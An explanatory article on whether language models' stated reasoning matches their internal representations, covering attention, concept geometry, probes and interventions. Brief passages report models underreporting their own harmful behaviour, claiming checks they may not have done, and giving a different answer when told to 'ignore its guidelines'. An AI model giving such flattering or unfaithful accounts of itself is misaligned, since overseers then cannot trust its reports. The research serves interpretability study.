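# Whether a language model's stated reasoning reflects its internal representations, and what users can inspect

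## How a language model produces an answer, and what can be called its reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. To produce an answer, a program picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. If users ask an assistant how it arrived at an answer, it will usually give a fluent account of the steps it took or the concepts it relied on. The network produces that account the same way it produces any other text, so the account can be fluent without accurately describing the network's internal computation. Researchers can study whether it is accurate because they can record that computation and, up to a point, interpret it.

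### From a prompt to the next word

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave their model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model continued it with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Before the text reaches the network, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The set of possible tokens is fixed in advance and typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on how models generate text. Suppose each of the eleven words here is one token. The network looks up a list of numbers for each of them. In Meta's Llama 3, each list has 4,096 numbers, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive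 Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026). At this stage, the list for "animal" is the same as it would be in a sentence about horses.

The eleven lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and the feedforward block works on each position separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the running list of numbers at that position. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, and they call the list at one layer and position an activation. A pattern in the activations that carries information about something, such as a country or a kind of animal, is a representation of that thing.

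Attention gives every position three more lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. In Hydari and Iqbal's worked example, the text is "refund order please", and the last position draws about 31% from "refund", 44% from "order" and 25% from itself. Because no position draws on later ones, the activations at "animal" in the spider prompt cannot contain anything about the webs mentioned after it. Whatever amounts to "spider" has to form at "spins" or later and affect the last position, "is", where the network produces its prediction.

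At the top of the stack, the network compares the final activation *h* at that last position with a learned list of numbers *w*ᵢ for every token *i* in the vocabulary:

*z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The first line gives each token a score (*b*ᵢ is a learned constant), and the second, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. In Hydari and Iqbal's example with four candidate tokens, scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The program may always take the top candidate, or it may draw at random in those proportions, in which case it picks a different token more than a third of the time. A pseudo-random number can therefore determine which of two answers a user gets. If the user then asks for an explanation, the model generates it starting from the answer it gave.

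Researchers can get a rough view of the middle of this process by applying the last step to an activation from partway up the stack. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, does this for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, on the similar prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers produce filler words such as "been" and "not". After layer 26, "spider" and "legs" are among the top candidates, and "eight" follows at layer 29. However, the network does not necessarily use a word that an observer can read from an activation. The evidence of use is stronger for Sonnet 4.5, because when Anthropic's researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from "8" to "6".

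### What stays fixed and what carries over

This arithmetic combines two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights include the lookup table for tokens, the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and the lists that score candidate tokens at the end. Training sets the weights, and they don't change while people use the model. The network computes the activations anew for each text. The list that scores the token "8" is the same in every conversation, but "8" scores highest after the spider prompt because the activations in *h* are different there.

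A conversation does not change the model's weights. If a user opens a new chat and asks about yesterday's answer, nothing from yesterday's computation is available to the model unless the surrounding software puts the old text back into the prompt.

Within one conversation, the program adds each chosen token to the text and also keeps the keys and values that attention computed for every earlier token at every layer. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) describes this store, which is usually called the key-value cache. The stored numbers stay valid because later tokens never change the activations at earlier positions. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) shows that the cache is an exact internal state in the mathematical sense, meaning that the cache and the incoming token together determine the next step's scores.

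A model's cache holds far more detail than its text, so in one sense the model has a private memory that the text does not reveal. But the cache is computed from the weights and the text, so anyone who has both can discard it and compute it again, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Chat users cannot do this because they lack the weights.

The stored numbers also flow only from lower layers to higher ones. In Krishnamurthy's equations, each layer takes as input what the layer below it produced at the current position and at earlier ones. A result that first appears at layer 29 can therefore reach only the layers above 29 at later positions. Only the chosen token goes back to the bottom of the stack, so the model has to write "spider" down for every layer of the next pass to be able to use it.

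### Three things that go by the name of reasoning

People use "reasoning" for the computation just described, in which the model forms something like "spider" on the way to "8". The only text this computation produces is the single token at its end, but it also stores keys and values in the cache.

"Reasoning" can also mean the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Ronacher's *What Is Reasoning* (2026) stresses how ordinary this text is. Developers train the model to write it in a separate section of the response, special tokens mark where that section begins and ends, and a parser separates it from the answer (companies with closed models usually hide it from users). The model learns where to put this text, and Ronacher reports that older models with thinking switched off sometimes wrote it into a command-line tool instead. The model still computes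 each token of a chain of thought with a full pass through its layers, so it can write "the animal is a spider" and then choose the next token based partly on information that doesn't appear in the text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also distinguishes a written scratchpad from concepts that are active in the network without being written down.

The last thing that can be called reasoning is the self-explanation, a model's account of why or how it gave an answer. Some papers, including *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), also count the chain of thought as a self-explanation. The two are worth keeping apart because a chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, while an explanation that the user requests afterwards can at best describe correctly how the model produced the answer.

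Self-explanations are one kind of self-report, which is any statement a model makes about its own states, methods or dispositions. "I'm uncertain" is a self-report, but as *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) points out, it describes a state rather than a step of reasoning.

### Faithful and plausible accounts

An account is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to the people who read it. The distinction goes back to Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 work, and most research on the subject now uses it.

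Suppose a model was trained on so many questions about web-spinning animals that the wording leads straight to "8", with no step that identifies an animal. When asked how it got the answer, it writes, "The animal is a spider, and spiders have eight legs." This explanation is plausible because it is correct about spiders and matches how a person would solve the problem, but it is unfaithful because the network did not reach the answer that way. Experiments in which researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that the same sentence would be roughly faithful for that model. A user can't tell from the sentence alone whether it is faithful.

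A correct answer doesn't show that a model's explanation is faithful to how it produced the answer. A model can faithfully describe how it reached a wrong answer, or defend a wrong answer with reasons that played no part in producing it. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite several studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

The same paper gives reasons to doubt that self-explanations are faithful at all. Asking for an explanation can alter the answer being explained, since a prompt that requests reasons sometimes changes a model's accuracy. The paper also argues that the network generates explanations by the same process as any other prediction, without access to information about that process. This second argument seems hasty, because when the model explains its "8", its attention can draw on keys and values stored while it was producing the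 "8", which carry information about the earlier computation. Only experiments can settle whether training has taught the network to use that information when it explains itself.

Such experiments are hard to design. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, and reach conclusions that vary between tasks and models. Anyone who has the weights can still record every number in the computation, but researchers lack a reliable way to translate those numbers into steps and reasons that they could compare with the model's account.

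One proxy for faithfulness is whether an explanation helps an outsider predict what the model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from every model it tested helped other models predict that model's behaviour, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8%. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong. However, an explanation could improve predictions by naming the right considerations while misdescribing how the network combined them.

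### Where a model's talk about itself comes from

If a model produces explanations by the same process as other text, they depend on what it learned in training to write about itself. Training has two main phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, nearly all of it written by people and about people. In post-training, developers turn the network into an assistant by first training it on example dialogues, then adjusting it towards answers that human raters, or models standing in for them, rate highly.

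Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, measured what each training phase contributes, using open models with published training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a pretraining collection of 383 billion tokens, and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later collection. It occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues for OLMo 2, the only assistant she studied. OLMo 2 referred to itself as an AI in the first person in 1.8% of sampled continuations before post-training, and in 31.1% after training on the dialogues.

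The resulting self-description was shallow. When asked whether it was conscious, the finished model answered no 23 times out of 25, but when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes 19 times out of 25. When Šekrst asked for a diary entry "as yourself", 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with river walks and birdsong. The model had learned the assistant's way of talking but kept the human one. Raters also choose between two pieces of text without being able to check whether a sentence about the model's inner state is true, so their choices cannot reward truth on that subject. The OLMo 2 model in these tests has about a billion parameters (another word for weights), and large commercial assistants go through far more post-training, so the diary result may well not apply to them.

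Pretraining, as well as post-training, shapes how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing what the pretraining text said about AI systems made models behave more like the systems described. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and post-training weakened the effect without removing it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory that would explain the influence of both stages, in which pretraining teaches a network to simulate many kinds of character and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this theory is right, a model may write a sentence such as "I checked each step" because the Assistant would say it, whether or not any checking took place.

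Models also predict their own behaviour poorly. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models, some in versions with and without reasoning, how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure, and compared the replies with what the models did. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with their behaviour (0.04, where 1 would be perfect). When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well (0.28). This suggests that the models relied mostly on general beliefs about AI assistants. The clearest effect of asking models about themselves was that they reported less harmful behaviour than they did for a generic agent.

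These results concern what models say about their conduct and character. They don't show whether a model can more accurately describe something more immediate, such as the concept it has just used or how it has just added two numbers. Does what a model says about itself match how its representations are organised and used? And who can check, when most people who rely on the answer have only the text?

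## How learned representations are organised

To check what a model says about its concepts, researchers need a description of those concepts that doesn't come from the model's own text, so they measure its activations. An activation is a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Researchers can record the activations for "Monday", "Tuesday" and "giraffe" and compute which points lie close together. The distances, angles and shapes that the points form are the representational geometry of these concepts, which anyone with the activations can calculate.

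The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies the matching entries of two vectors, adds the results, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96, so the two point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0, so they are at right angles (orthogonal). Vectors that point in opposite directions have a similarity of −1. A hundred concepts give a table of 4,950 pairwise similarities, which researchers can compare with a table from another layer, another model, or people who rated the same pairs.

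Distances and angles between a model's representations can show that information is present and easy to read, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention, such as the swap of "spider" for "ant". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields talk about representation, distinguishes between states that carry information, states that carry it in a format later processing could read, and states that the system uses. By the loosest of these standards, a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

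### Features as directions

Most research on the subject assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, as

*f*(*x*) = *z*₁(*x*)*a*₁ + *z*₂(*x*)*a*₂ + … + *z*ₘ(*x*)*a*ₘ

Here *f*(*x*) is the vector for a text *x*. Each *a* is a feature, a fixed direction that represents one property of the text, such as whether it mentions cats, and each *z* is a number for how strongly that property is present. The paper proves that under a natural version of the hypothesis only one set of features fits a given model, so an analyst would discover the features rather than choose them. It also acknowledges that some readers may see such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the hypothesis.

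A simple way to estimate a concept's direction is to average a model's activations over texts about the concept and subtract the average over other texts. The resulting vector may have little to do with the word for the concept. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) compared such vectors with the direction that most strongly makes a model write the concept's name. For emotions, the average cosine between the vector and this direction was 0.06 and 0.09 in two DeepSeek models. For mathematical concepts, the median was 0.02 and 0.01, close to what unrelated directions would give.

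A model probably needs to represent many more features than its activations have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks do this through superposition. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) restate the proposal in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, describing an activation as a sum of features that far outnumber its dimensions, have nearly orthogonal directions, and are active only a few at a time.

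Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose a network has to store three features:

- "cat" = (1, 0)
- "Paris" = (−0.5, 0.87)
- "tax" = (−0.5, −0.87)

If a model represents "cat", "Paris" and "tax" as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. A text about cats alone produces the activation (1, 0). Its dot product with each direction is 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for the other two, so the reading is exact if later layers ignore negative values. A text about cats in Paris produces (0.5, 0.87). The dot products are then 0.5 for "cat" and "Paris" and −1 for "tax", which identifies the right features at half their strength. If all three features are active, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost.

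With thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions can be much closer to perpendicular. Gangloff puts the typical cosine between them at about ±0.017 in the smaller DeepSeek model and ±0.014 in the larger one, so features that occur together interfere with each other much less than in the example. The drawback is that a single entry in an activation usually means nothing by itself. In the example, the first entry takes part in all three features, so a reader couldn't tell from that entry alone which one was active.

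### Clusters and hierarchies

Activations for similar things tend to form clusters. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from classic psychology experiments. For each of more than 40 language models, an algorithm grouped the items using only the distances between their vectors. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories, the groupings scored about 0.55 at the models' best layers.

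Categories also nest, since robins are birds and birds are animals. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) proposes a geometry for this. After a suitable rescaling of the space, a category's vector is at right angles to the step from it to any of its subcategories. For example, suppose "animal" is (2, 0), "bird" is (2, 1) and "mammal" is (2, −1). The step from "animal" to "bird" is (0, 1), at right angles to "animal", so switching from bird to mammal leaves the animal part unchanged. The members of a simple category form a simplex, a shape with one corner for each member (a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four). The group tested this in Google's Gemma model, using 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

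*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the result concerns only the weights that score candidate tokens, and that the method handles only single-token concepts, so it can't place "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player". *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an article on the forum LessWrong, raises a more damaging objection. It argues that the same orthogonality and shapes appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. This is to be expected in a space with thousands of dimensions, where almost any two unrelated directions are close to orthogonal and four random points form a tetrahedron. Orthogonality is therefore weak evidence of hierarchy unless made-up categories fail to show it.

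There is better evidence for a looser kind of hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports that the first principal components, the directions along which a set of points varies most, separate the broad branches of WordNet, and later components separate finer branches. The pattern appears in language models and also in word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. So the hierarchy is real, but it can arise from word co-occurrence alone.

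Mathematics allows a stricter test because definitions settle which concept includes which. For example, every field is a ring, but not every ring is a field. Gangloff found that averaged concept vectors reflected how close two structures were in the network of definitions, but not which included the other, and that Park and colleagues' orthogonality did not hold. Simple word statistics captured closeness at least as well as these vectors did. However, a classifier trained on the activations could tell whether an object was an instance of a given structure, while the same classifier failed on word statistics. So these models represent inclusion in a form that averaging misses.

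### The days of the week

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two openly available models, for features that need at least two dimensions because no rotation splits them into parts that vary independently or never occur together. They found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday day 6, an ideal circle places day *α* at

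circle(*α*) = (cos(2π*α*/7), sin(2π*α*/7))

If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees, neighbouring days are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. Tuesday is at 51.4 degrees, the point (0.62, 0.78). "Three days after" is a rotation by three steps, or 154.3 degrees, which takes Tuesday to Friday at 205.7 degrees, the point (−0.90, −0.43). The same rotation works across the end of the week. Saturday is at 257.1 degrees, and adding 154.3 gives 411.4, which is a full turn plus Tuesday's 51.4.

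Real models come close to this. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports gaps of 44.3 to 59.8 degrees in Llama-3.1-8B.

A model that represents the days of the week in a circle can't necessarily use it to calculate with days. Engels and colleagues tested three models on all 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2, which also has the circle, got 8, about as many as guessing would give. For Mistral and Llama, the researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the later layers get the day from the circle.

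The day of the week can be read from a circle in a model's activations even if the model doesn't calculate by rotating around that circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds ordinary numbers and then converts the sum back into a day or month. If the model said it had "moved three steps round the week", its explanation would fit the geometry of its activations but misdescribe its method.

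It is also unclear whether positions between the days on the circle represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous scale of time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts in Llama, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. When they moved the activation for the day halfway towards a neighbouring day in sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the hour the model predicted changed by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). A shift of the same size outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours.

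Sentences that left open which of two days was meant didn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either. Their activations mostly stayed in the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre, by 21 to 27% when the sentence favoured neither day. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle is really seven separate states, like spokes without a rim. Weekdays are an easy case for that conclusion because language has no word for the point between Monday and Tuesday. A continuous quantity such as colour may look different.

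In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) attribute the circle of months to how often the months occur near each other in text. This frequency depends almost entirely on how many months apart two months are, so in a table of these frequencies, each row is the row above shifted by one step. The main patterns of variation in any such table are sine and cosine waves, and plotting the slowest sine against the slowest cosine produces a circle. The researchers proved this for models like word2vec and found that the predicted shapes match those in large language models. The circle remained when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, because many other words vary with the time of year and preserve the order of the calendar.

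### How human-like the structure is

People group, nest and order concepts too, so it is tempting to call this organisation human-like. The evidence depends heavily on the test.

The most favourable evidence comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions paired with the right words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and recorded the activation from which the model had to predict "moon". The model produced the right word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24. Similarities between these activations correlated at 0.776 with people's similarity ratings for a standard set of word pairs, compared with 0.464 for FastText, an older set of fixed word vectors. The activations also predicted which of three pictured objects people would pick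 as the odd one out in 52.4% of cases, compared with 43.5% for FastText and 33.3% for guessing.

People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues tested whether "robin" is also closer than "penguin" to "bird" in language models' vectors. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and human ratings of typicality was below 0.2. They conclude that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do and lose shades of meaning in the process.

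The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Xu and colleagues gave the model a definition and many examples, then took the activation just before it named the concept. Shani and colleagues' main typicality figures come from the lookup table at the bottom of the network, before context has any effect. They found even weaker correlations with activations from higher layers, so the choice of layer can't fully explain the difference. But the cosine similarity between "robin" and "bird" is a crude measure of typicality, and low scores may be due as much to this measure as to the model.

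The agreement on broad categories looks solid, but it is less impressive given that two older methods, Word2vec and GloVe, matched the human categories about as well as recent language models did in Shani and colleagues' test. Learning which words occur near each other is evidently enough for a system to sort furniture from birds as people do.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) warn that a network can behave perfectly even when its internal representations are badly organised. They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred one over many generations by selecting images they liked, and the group produced the other by standard training. In the bred network, both halves of the skull came largely from the same computation, and changing a single weight could widen the mouth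 without altering the rest. In the trained network, changing almost any weight distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect each other.

Their case that large language models share this problem is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that more training data could have hidden the fracture without repairing it. That is possible, but it means that correct answers can never count against their hypothesis, so testing it requires examining a model's internals. The results so far are mixed. Feucht and colleagues found that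 Llama-3.1-8B uses largely the same 28 neurons to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, which is the kind of reuse that a fractured network would lack. However, Kumar and colleagues cite work on a model trained on the board game Othello that had learned many rules for particular squares instead of the general rules of the game.

If some of a model's concepts are fractured, its explanations of its own reasoning are also harder to interpret. A model that says it "used addition" may have several unconnected mechanisms that fit the description, and a reader couldn't tell from that statement which one it used.

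### How the structure changes with layer and prompt

The geometry of a model's concepts differs from layer to layer. In Shani and colleagues' tests, the layers that separated categories best were worse at preserving how typical each member was. The layer that separated categories best also changed during training, moving from layer 29 to layer 23 in OLMo-7B, an open model with published training checkpoints.

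The weekday circle also depends on position in the text. Feucht and colleagues found it at the word for the starting day throughout Llama-3.1-8B. At the last position in the question, where the model predicts its answer, a circle for the answer appeared reliably only from layers 22 to 25, although the answer itself had begun to emerge by layer 18. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the circle at layer 2, the model's output jumped from one day to the next. At layer 28 the output changed smoothly, probably because that layer is so close to the output that each point on the circle translates almost directly into probabilities for the next token. A claim that Llama represents the week as a circle therefore needs to specify the layer and the position in the text.

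The preceding text also affects representations, though often only modestly. Gupta and colleagues took thousands of web page excerpts that ended in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. Changing the context shifted the representations of all seven days together and largely preserved their arrangement. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the arrangement changed at first as the prompt included more examples. They compared the table of similarities between concepts under each prompt with the table formed after 120 examples. The match was 0.800 after one example and 0.970 after 24, so the structure settled once the prompt had made the task clear.

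A prompt can also change how a model organises concepts. *In-Context Learning of Representations*, a 2025 paper cited by Karkada and colleagues, used prompts that listed items in the order of a random walk on a grid, so that each item was a neighbour of the one before it. The model's activations took on a geometry shaped by the prompt. A model's description of how it organises a set of concepts could therefore be accurate in one conversation and wrong in the next.

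## What interpretability methods can establish

Researchers use different methods to find a pattern in a model's activations and to learn what the pattern does. For example, anyone with Llama's activations can find the weekdays arranged in a circle, but the model doesn't calculate by rotating around it. Probes show that information is present in the activations, and interventions can show that the model uses it. Researchers use attribution graphs to try to explain the whole computation behind an answer, which is much harder.

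Baker and colleagues set three standards for a representation. Level 1 requires that it carry information, Level 2 that the information be in a usable format, and Level 3 that the system actually use it. They don't rank the levels, which suit different kinds of research. But testing whether a model's explanation is faithful requires Level 3 evidence, because the explanation is a claim about what produced the answer. A full account of the computation requires more, because researchers can know that a model uses a state without knowing how.

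### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. They collect texts, label each one (as urgent or not urgent, say), record the activation *h* at some layer, and fit

*P*(urgent | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

Training adjusts the direction *w* and the constant *b* until urgent texts get probabilities near 1 and the others near 0. For example, if *w* is (2, −1) and *b* is −0.5, the activation (1, 0.5) scores 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which σ turns into a probability of 73%. Researchers then test the probe on texts they left out of training.

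Baker and colleagues place this method at Level 2 because a probe this simple succeeds only if the information is in a form that the next layer could easily extract. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the information is absent. For instance, the signals that leave the retina contain the information needed to recognise an object, but a simple classifier can't extract it until the brain has processed them further. A more powerful probe would find more, but it might do work that the model never does, so its success wouldn't show that the model can use the information.

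A probe is trained to separate two groups of texts and can succeed by using any difference between them, so its success doesn't show that it detects the intended property. Even if the probe does detect that property, the model may not use it.

### Medical hazards in Qwen 2.5 7B

Both problems affect a study that seems to show that a model's internal representations hold far more information than its answers give users. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 400 medical cases. A physician wrote half of them, and the other half were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Physicians judged that 144 cases involved hazards, such as overdoses and allergic reactions.

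The model replied to each case in its own words, and a program counted a hazard as caught if the reply contained a phrase like "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, the model caught 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%. Basu and colleagues also trained a probe on the activations at each of the model's 28 layers. The best probe, at layer 23, separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. They subtracted the sensitivity from the AUROC and reported the result as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

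AUROC and sensitivity are not comparable. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so it measures ranking and involves no cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of hazards that a system detects at a particular cut-off, and it does not account for false alarms. If a probe gave every hazard a score of 0.4 and every harmless case 0.2, its AUROC would be 100%, but its sensitivity at a cut-off of 0.5 would be zero. A system that raised the alarm every time would have a sensitivity of 100% and an AUROC of 50%.

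Accuracy is a fairer basis for comparison. The probe at layer 23 classified 96.3% of cases correctly, and the model's replies were right in 281 of the 400 cases, or 70.3%. Comparing accuracy halves the gap, and part of what remains comes from how the replies were scored. The model often wrote phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the scoring program didn't recognise. A better program raised the measured sensitivity from 45.1% to 72.9%. The probe also had the advantage of training on the physicians' labels, while the model had only a short instruction.

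It is also unclear how much of the probe's success comes from recognising hazards. Hazards made up 66% of the cases the physician wrote but only 6% of the real messages. A classifier that only recognised the physician's cases and called them all hazards would be right 80% of the time and have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe does better, so it must also detect something else, but writing style could account for much of its score. Its AUROC was already 96% at the lowest layer, before most of the network's processing, which suggests that many hazards can be identified from the choice of words. The study does show that Qwen's activations contain information about hazards, which is a much weaker claim than saying that Qwen "knows" which patients are in danger.

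### Steering and patching

To find out whether a model uses information, researchers change an activation while the model is running and see what happens to the output. The simplest such intervention is steering, which adds a direction *v* to the activation with a chosen strength *α*:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Basu and colleagues took the average activation for the hazards Qwen had caught, subtracted the average for those it had missed, and scaled the result to length 1. If this direction controlled whether the model flagged a hazard, adding it should have turned misses into catches. At strength 1, it corrected 5 of the 79 misses and turned 5 of the 65 catches into misses, about the same as a random direction (7 and 7). At strength 10, it corrected 19 misses and created 4. The group ran out of computing time to test a random direction at that strength, but at strength 5 a random direction created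 more misses than it corrected. So the direction probably has some influence on what the model recommends, though three quarters of the original misses remained at strength 10.

The random comparison matters because almost any disturbance changes some answers. The same study tested Steerling-8B, a model built to route its predictions through 33,732 named concepts. Switching off the concepts most closely tied to hazards corrected 17 of 85 misses, while switching off random concepts corrected 26.

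Activation patching avoids invented directions by copying activations from one real run into another. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the procedure as three runs. Applied to the spider example, it would go like this:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and researchers store all its activations.
2. In the corrupt run, it reads the same sentence about an animal that builds anthills.
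3. In the patched run, it reads one of the two sentences again, but researchers replace the activation at one layer and position with the one from the other run.

If putting the ant activation into the spider sentence destroys the answer "8", the original activation was necessary for it. If putting the spider activation into the ant sentence produces "8", that activation was sufficient. Researchers often measure the effect with the margin between the scores of two candidate answers,

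*m* = *z*(8) − *z*(6)

and report how far the patch reduces it. A patch that lowers the margin from 3 to 1 has removed two thirds of the model's preference for "8", although the model still answers "8".

Interventions can mislead by putting the network into a state that never occurs naturally. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B multiple-choice questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons, which are individual values computed inside the feedforward blocks. Setting them to zero cut the margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. That would normally count as good evidence that the selected neurons help the model recall capitals. However, the neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so replacing their values with those from other capital questions did almost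 nothing. Later layers evidently depend on that constant signal and work less well without it, but there is no sign that it contains information about particular capitals.

Copying real values reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Yavuz also tested three small models on questions that combine two facts. In one, the answer is "Scar" and the intermediate fact is Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying 12 neurons' values from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made Qwen3-1.7B answer "Simba". Across the three models, the same procedure switched the answer to the intermediate fact in 26 of 32 cases, and using random neurons never did. But copying values from an unrelated question also cut the margin for the right answer by 85 to 92% in a typical case, so much of the effect came from disrupting the original answer rather than from supplying the intermediate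 fact.

A strong intervention can also have side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying features linked to refusal made a model harder to trick into answering harmful requests, but also worse at unrelated benchmark tasks. An intervention that has no effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the targeted state, since other components may perform the same function.

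Even a well-controlled intervention may not show what a state represents. Baker and colleagues cite the frog's optic tectum, a part of the brain that responds to small dark moving spots and controls its snapping at prey. Researchers have known for decades that the frog uses these signals, but they still disagree about what the signals represent.

### A miscounted list

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) uses a probe and interventions to study a simple counting failure. When the prompt lists the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asks how often it appears, Llama-3.2-1B always answers 8 and the larger Llama-3.2-3B always answers 14.

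To find out whether the right number was available inside the models, Venkatesh trained a probe at every layer to predict the count from the activation at the last position, using 13 prompts with 3 to 15 repetitions. The measure of success was

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*n* − *n̂*)² / Σ(*n* − *n̄*)²

where *n* is the true count, *n̂* is the probe's prediction for a prompt left out of its training, and *n̄* is the average count. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. In the smaller Llama, the probe scored above 0.99 at every layer after the initial lookup table, including the layer where the wrong answer appeared.

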